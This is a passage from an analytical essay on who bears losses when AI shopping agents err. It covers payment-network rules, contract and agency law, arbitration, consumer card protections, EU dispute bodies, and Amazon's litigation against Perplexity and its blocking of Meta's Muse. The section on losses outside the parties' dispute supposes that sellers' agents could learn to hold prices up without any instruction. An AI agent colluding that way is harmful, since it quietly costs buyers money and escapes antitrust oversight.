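The companies that write these rules have money at stake in them. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is moving to whoever decides what the software may do. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, thinks private standards work well for identity and payments, because everybody gains when systems can connect, but badly for liability, because each participant would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. In the holiday example, the loss could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the supplier of the model that misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms for the buyer, the platform that ranked the options, or the company that processed the payment.

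The 2026 rules mostly support her. AP2 and Verifiable Intent record authority without deciding who pays, Mastercard's principles don't address liability, and ChatGPT Wallet relies on card rules that predate agents. But Visa assigned responsibility to the cardholder, who does not vote on its rules, and American Express chose to take on some of the loss itself. Private bodies can therefore settle liability, though Visa's choice suggests they find it easiest when the party that pays has no say in the rules.

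Wagman's model for a better rule came from the card networks. When they introduced chip cards, they made whichever side had not adopted the technology pay for certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade. The rule worked partly because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader. Some facts in agent disputes are equally easy to check, such as whether the provider kept a signed instruction or whether the seller stated a figure for quality. A network could make a provider without a signed instruction pay when its customer disputes what they asked for.

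For cases without such a fact, Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most easily. In the $600 case it was probably the seller, who had the file and could have counted the duplicates in seconds and disclosed the number. The buyer's agent could have asked, but only the seller could answer. With the second snowboard, it was the agent's supplier, if the agent's software could look up what the employee already owned. The hotel in Portland, Maine, could hardly have known that its guest wanted Portland, Oregon, but the agent could have asked him before it paid, so under this test the agent's supplier would bear most of the $250.

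Suppliers have little reason to accept such a rule voluntarily. They could pass the cost on in their prices or buy insurance, but Wagman argues that insurers can price this risk only once somebody has assigned it. A supplier may also earn money from the merchants its agent chooses between. OpenAI takes no share of Wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman warns that business models change and that users would not see the conflict of interest. She proposes that suppliers owe their users a duty of loyalty, as financial advisers do, and disclose any payment that influences an agent's choice. A card network could require the disclosure as a condition of registration, but someone with access to the agent's records would have to check whether the supplier had met its duty of loyalty.

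## What courts and statutes leave to private bodies

Unless a card network adopts a rule like Wagman's, general law determines who bears the loss from an agent's misunderstanding. It also determines when a deal made by software is binding and which rights a platform's terms cannot remove.

### Who is bound when an agent clicks "agree"

The owner in the $600 dispute might argue that no person ever accepted the deal, but that argument is unlikely to succeed under American law. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) lets two programs form a contract for the people who use them. Every state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. In Massachusetts's version, *Automated transactions; contracts*, programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Maine's version also leaves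 the terms of the contract to the ordinary law that applies to it. The owner therefore has a contract, but the statute doesn't define "clean".

Courts have dealt with words like this before. In a 1960 New York case, a Swiss buyer ordered frozen "chicken" expecting young birds for frying, and the seller sent older stewing chickens. The judge found that the trade used the word both ways, and he ruled for the seller because the buyer had to prove the narrower meaning and had not done so. By the same reasoning, the owner would have to prove that data traders use "clean" to mean free of duplicates. A private adjudicator could easily adopt this rule.

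The 1999 statute lets a person who mistypes an order on a seller's automated site undo the order if the site offered no chance to correct the error and the person reports it promptly. The rule covers only a person's own mistakes, so it doesn't help a principal whose agent made the error.

An agent that exceeds its instructions raises a harder problem. With human agents, courts look first at actual authority, meaning what the principal allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* distinguishes express authority, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, from implied authority, such as the discretion an agent has when told to place the usual grocery order. An agent without actual authority can still bind its principal through apparent authority, which exists when the principal's conduct leads the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission.

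American courts may not treat software as an agent in this sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that judges often consult, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so that person is responsible for its malfunctions. Under either approach, courts would probably hold the owner to a $600 deal despite a secret cap of $400. In the server hardware case, where the buyer lowered its limit during the negotiation, the buyer would probably bear the loss if the seller had seen only the old limit. The seller's position would be weaker if it could have checked the current limit but didn't.

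Sellers are also responsible for their software. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer because its website chatbot had given wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

In 2024 the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, approved a model law for contracts made by software, which reaches similar results. Under the model law, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system, unless the parties agreed on another procedure (UNCITRAL, 2025). It still counts if the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, however, the other side cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

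If the owner's agent offers $6,000 for a list advertised at $600, the seller should realise that something has gone wrong, so the exception would protect the owner. It would not help the Anthropic employee with two identical snowboards, because the seller had no reason to know about the first one. The model law has no force until a country enacts it, and consumer protection law takes precedence over it.

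Under UNCITRAL's guide, an automated system can also start a dispute process under the contract for its user, so an agent could file a complaint that counts as its principal's own. Stone's draft procedure is more cautious and lets only the principal or a delegate file. The European Law Institute is working on contract terms that businesses could use to settle such questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

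### Whether an agent can agree to arbitration

Many online shops include an arbitration clause in their terms. When a shopper disputes the clause, American courts ask whether the site displayed the terms conspicuously and whether the shopper clearly accepted them. An agent can read all the terms in a second, but its principal may never see them.

No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 seems to decide whether an AI agent's click binds its principal to arbitration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems. In August 2026, a federal appeals court still found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do.

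The closest guide is Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark (2017), a Supreme Court case about human agents. Two women with powers of attorney signed arbitration agreements when their relatives entered a Kentucky nursing home. The state's highest court refused to enforce the agreements because neither power of attorney specifically mentioned giving up the right to a jury trial. The Supreme Court reversed because a state may not make arbitration agreements harder to form than other contracts.

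A state therefore probably couldn't require a principal's explicit permission before an AI agent accepts arbitration, unless it required the same for other contract terms. Principals could still instruct their agents to refuse arbitration clauses. But if an agent ignored that instruction, a seller who had never seen it could argue that the agent had apparent authority to accept the clause.

### Consumer rights that a platform cannot remove

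If a shopper tells an agent to buy a blue coat for at most $200 and the agent buys a red one for $250, whether American law helps the shopper depends largely on the kind of card used to pay.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect debit card users against unauthorised payments. According to Goodwin, however, a payment is presumed authorised if the shopper gave the agent the card details, even when the agent went beyond what the shopper intended. The shopper can end this presumption only for later payments, by telling the bank that the agent no longer has permission. Regulation E also doesn't cover complaints about the goods.

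Under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z, a credit card payment is authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its limits. But the shopper can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. If her agent ordered a red coat and the shop sent a green one, she could ask the bank to remove the charge. If the shop sent the red coat, the charge is harder to dispute. She could refuse the parcel and say she never accepted it, but ordinary sales law gives a buyer no general right to reject goods that match the order.

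| Payment | The agent exceeded its instructions | The goods differ from the order | A thief used the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer debit card | Presumed authorised | No claim under Regulation E | Loss usually capped at $50 to $500, depending on how soon the consumer reports it |
| Consumer credit card | Probably authorised | The cardholder can dispute the charge with the bank | Loss capped at $50 |
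| Business bank transfer | Binding if the bank followed the agreed security procedure | No claim against the bank | Often binding on the same condition |

The last row comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. Goodwin explains that a payment binds a bank's customer, even if nobody authorised it, when the bank follows a commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith. The owner of the $600 list bought it for his firm, so he would generally fall outside the consumer rules on debit payments and billing disputes. He would depend on the network's chargeback rules, the marketplace, or his contract with the seller.

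A debit cardholder who receives the wrong coat can still ask for a chargeback under the network's rules, but the network could narrow that protection without a change in the law. Credit card rights are more secure because a bank cannot refuse to investigate a billing dispute just because a shop's terms describe agent purchases as final. Consumers also cannot waive the protections of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act by agreement.

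These laws don't guarantee a public judge, however. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a borrower with a Truth in Lending claim could not avoid arbitration merely because her agreement did not mention the costs. A private arbitrator may therefore decide whether a bank broke a public law. The arbitrator has to apply that law, but a court will not normally correct a mistaken ruling.

The statutes also do little to settle a dispute between a shopper and the company that supplies the agent. Goodwin expects courts to decide these disputes case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist. The shopper with the red coat has her strongest complaint against the supplier, but would have to pursue it under the supplier's terms.

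British credit card users have a stronger claim. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, the card issuer is liable alongside the seller for misrepresentation or breach of contract when an item costs more than £100 and up to £30,000. If the seller's agent falsely described the coat, the buyer could recover from the card issuer. The company that supplies the buyer's agent could weaken this right by taking the buyer's money and paying the seller itself, because the protection depends on a link between the card issuer, the buyer and the seller. If the buyer's own agent ordered the wrong colour, section 75 does not help, because the seller has not broken the contract.

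### Arbitration in the United States and the European Union

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written agreement to arbitrate as enforceable as any other contract. American courts apply it to most consumer contracts, including those that ban class actions. If the loser doesn't pay, the winner can ask a court to turn the award into a judgment. Judges can set an award aside for reasons such as corruption, evident partiality, or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but not simply because the arbitrator misread the evidence or the law.

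A 2013 European Union directive takes the opposite approach for consumers. An agreement made before a dispute arises does not bind a consumer if it takes away the right to go to court. An EU shopper who loses before a private body can therefore still sue the seller. This protects her from a biased forum that the seller chose. But few people will go to court over a red coat, so the private ruling will often be final in practice.

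The EU also provides outside review of some platform decisions, such as removing a listing or suspending an account. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, users can take these disputes to an independent body that a national regulator has certified, though small platforms are exempt. If a marketplace deleted the data seller's listing as misleading, the seller could seek a review. The owner could not use this process to recover his $600, because his dispute is with the seller.

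These bodies can't force a platform to comply with their decisions, but the platform must engage with them in good faith. Platforms generally pay the fees, even when they win, and users pay little or nothing. One of the larger bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, opened in late 2024 with money from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board. It initially charged platforms €95 per case.

By August 2025 Appeals Centre Europe had received almost 10,000 complaints, though only about a third were within its remit. It had issued more than 1,500 decisions, over three quarters of them against the platform. Some of these were default rulings, made because the platform hadn't supplied the content in question. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 the certified bodies reviewed about 1,800 disputes over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platforms' decisions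 in 52% of the cases they closed. Nearly all of these disputes concerned social media posts, not trade.

Users choose which decisions to challenge, so the rates do not show how often platforms err. They also don't show that the bodies are impartial. Users pick the body, as trademark owners pick the provider in domain name disputes, so a body that often rules for users may attract more cases and fees.

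### Losses outside the two parties' dispute

The $600 list contains the names and email addresses of real people. If the seller collected them unlawfully, the dispute over duplicates doesn't address the harm to those people. They have no contract with either firm, so they never agreed to the marketplace's rules and cannot file a complaint there. The two firms may prefer that nobody asks whether the collection was lawful. Escrow doesn't help, because the program can release the payment even if the list is unlawful. A data protection regulator can investigate without either firm's consent.

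Buyers may never notice what they lose when sellers' agents collude. Suppose competition would bring the price of such a list down to $400, but the main sellers' agents all hold it at $600. Each buyer loses $200 and still receives exactly what the seller described. In 2015 a seller of posters on Amazon Marketplace pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with competitors by agreeing to use particular pricing algorithms.

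That prosecution depended on an agreement between people. Agents might learn, without any instruction or message, not to undercut each other, and American law against price fixing generally requires an agreement. A marketplace is well placed to detect the pattern because it sees every price. But a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices rise, as long as buyers don't leave.

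Private arbitration can make collusion harder to challenge. In American Express v. Italian Colors (2013), merchants accused the card company of abusing its market power. Each merchant could recover at most $38,549, and proving the case would have cost several hundred thousand dollars. The Supreme Court still enforced the clause that made each merchant arbitrate alone. Public enforcers can avoid this problem. In 2002 the court ruled that a federal agency can sue an employer even if the affected worker had agreed to arbitrate, because the agency was not a party to that agreement.

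### Amazon against Perplexity and Meta

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is about whether outside agents may use its store at all. The Assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, can shop on Amazon for a user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store, and Perplexity declined to add a label that would let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant's traffic. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against computer hacking, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon while the case continued.

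On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order. The federal law requires a plaintiff to show, among other things, that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court read "access" as entering the computer system itself. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool.

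This matches the general approach to contracts made by software, which attributes a program's actions to the person who uses it. It may also shift legal risk to shoppers. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court worried Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. But the court also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users. In comments on the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against its own customers.

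The judges limited their ruling to the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. On September 10 the appeals court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon's latest filing is an amended complaint from September 21, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). It relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. No court has ruled on the accusation yet, but it could matter because the appeals court had accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

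Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, on September 20 without waiting for a judge, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It made the same comparison in an earlier statement about Perplexity, and complained that Comet gave customers a worse shopping experience.

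Some of Amazon's reasons for blocking Meta's Muse assistant concern security. Amazon told GeekWire that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Other reasons are commercial, since agents skip the personalised pages Amazon shows shoppers. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant. In *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, Bishop (2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

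Amazon's dispute staff could not credibly judge this conflict, because Amazon wrote the rule, enforces it and gains from it. An outside court could consider what shoppers would lose. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". But the court took away only one of Amazon's legal tools, and Amazon could still shut out Muse with software and its own terms.

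The block also weakens the idea that an AI supplier could act as a guild for shoppers, comparing their complaints and moving their business elsewhere. A platform can keep out suppliers that might do this, unless competition law or a new statute forces it to admit them. Shoppers would then have to choose between the platform and their agent, and Amazon would have little reason to supply an agent that reported Amazon's bad rulings.

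### Whether private systems depend on courts

Supporters of private order can point to the millions of disputes that eBay, PayPal and Taobao decide without a judge. These companies control the payment, and few people would sue over a $100 purchase, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly explains why sellers accept the results. For refunds between users of the same platform, private systems have in practice replaced courts.

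Courts and regulators matter more for the companies that run these systems. A state attorney general ended the National Arbitration Forum's consumer business, and a federal regulator made PayPal pay customers over its credit product. A platform that decides disputes fairly may do so partly because officials could demand its records.

The effect of threatening legal action is hard to measure because the threat works best when nobody has to sue. One test would be to compare private systems with and without courts behind them. The open registries for AI agents, with their anonymous users and mostly fake reviewers, come close to having no courts behind them. But they also lack a platform that checks identities and can withhold money, so their failure doesn't show how a well-run private tribunal would do without courts.

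The choice also depends on what a court costs. The British Columbia tribunal that ruled against Air Canada handles small claims online, and it awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. A public body can therefore decide a dispute about the size of the one over the customer list. AI agents could make such tribunals easier to use by preparing claims and gathering records, though the tribunals would need money to handle the extra cases.

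Cheaper courts would help less against foreign or anonymous sellers, and buyers who deal with them would still need escrow.
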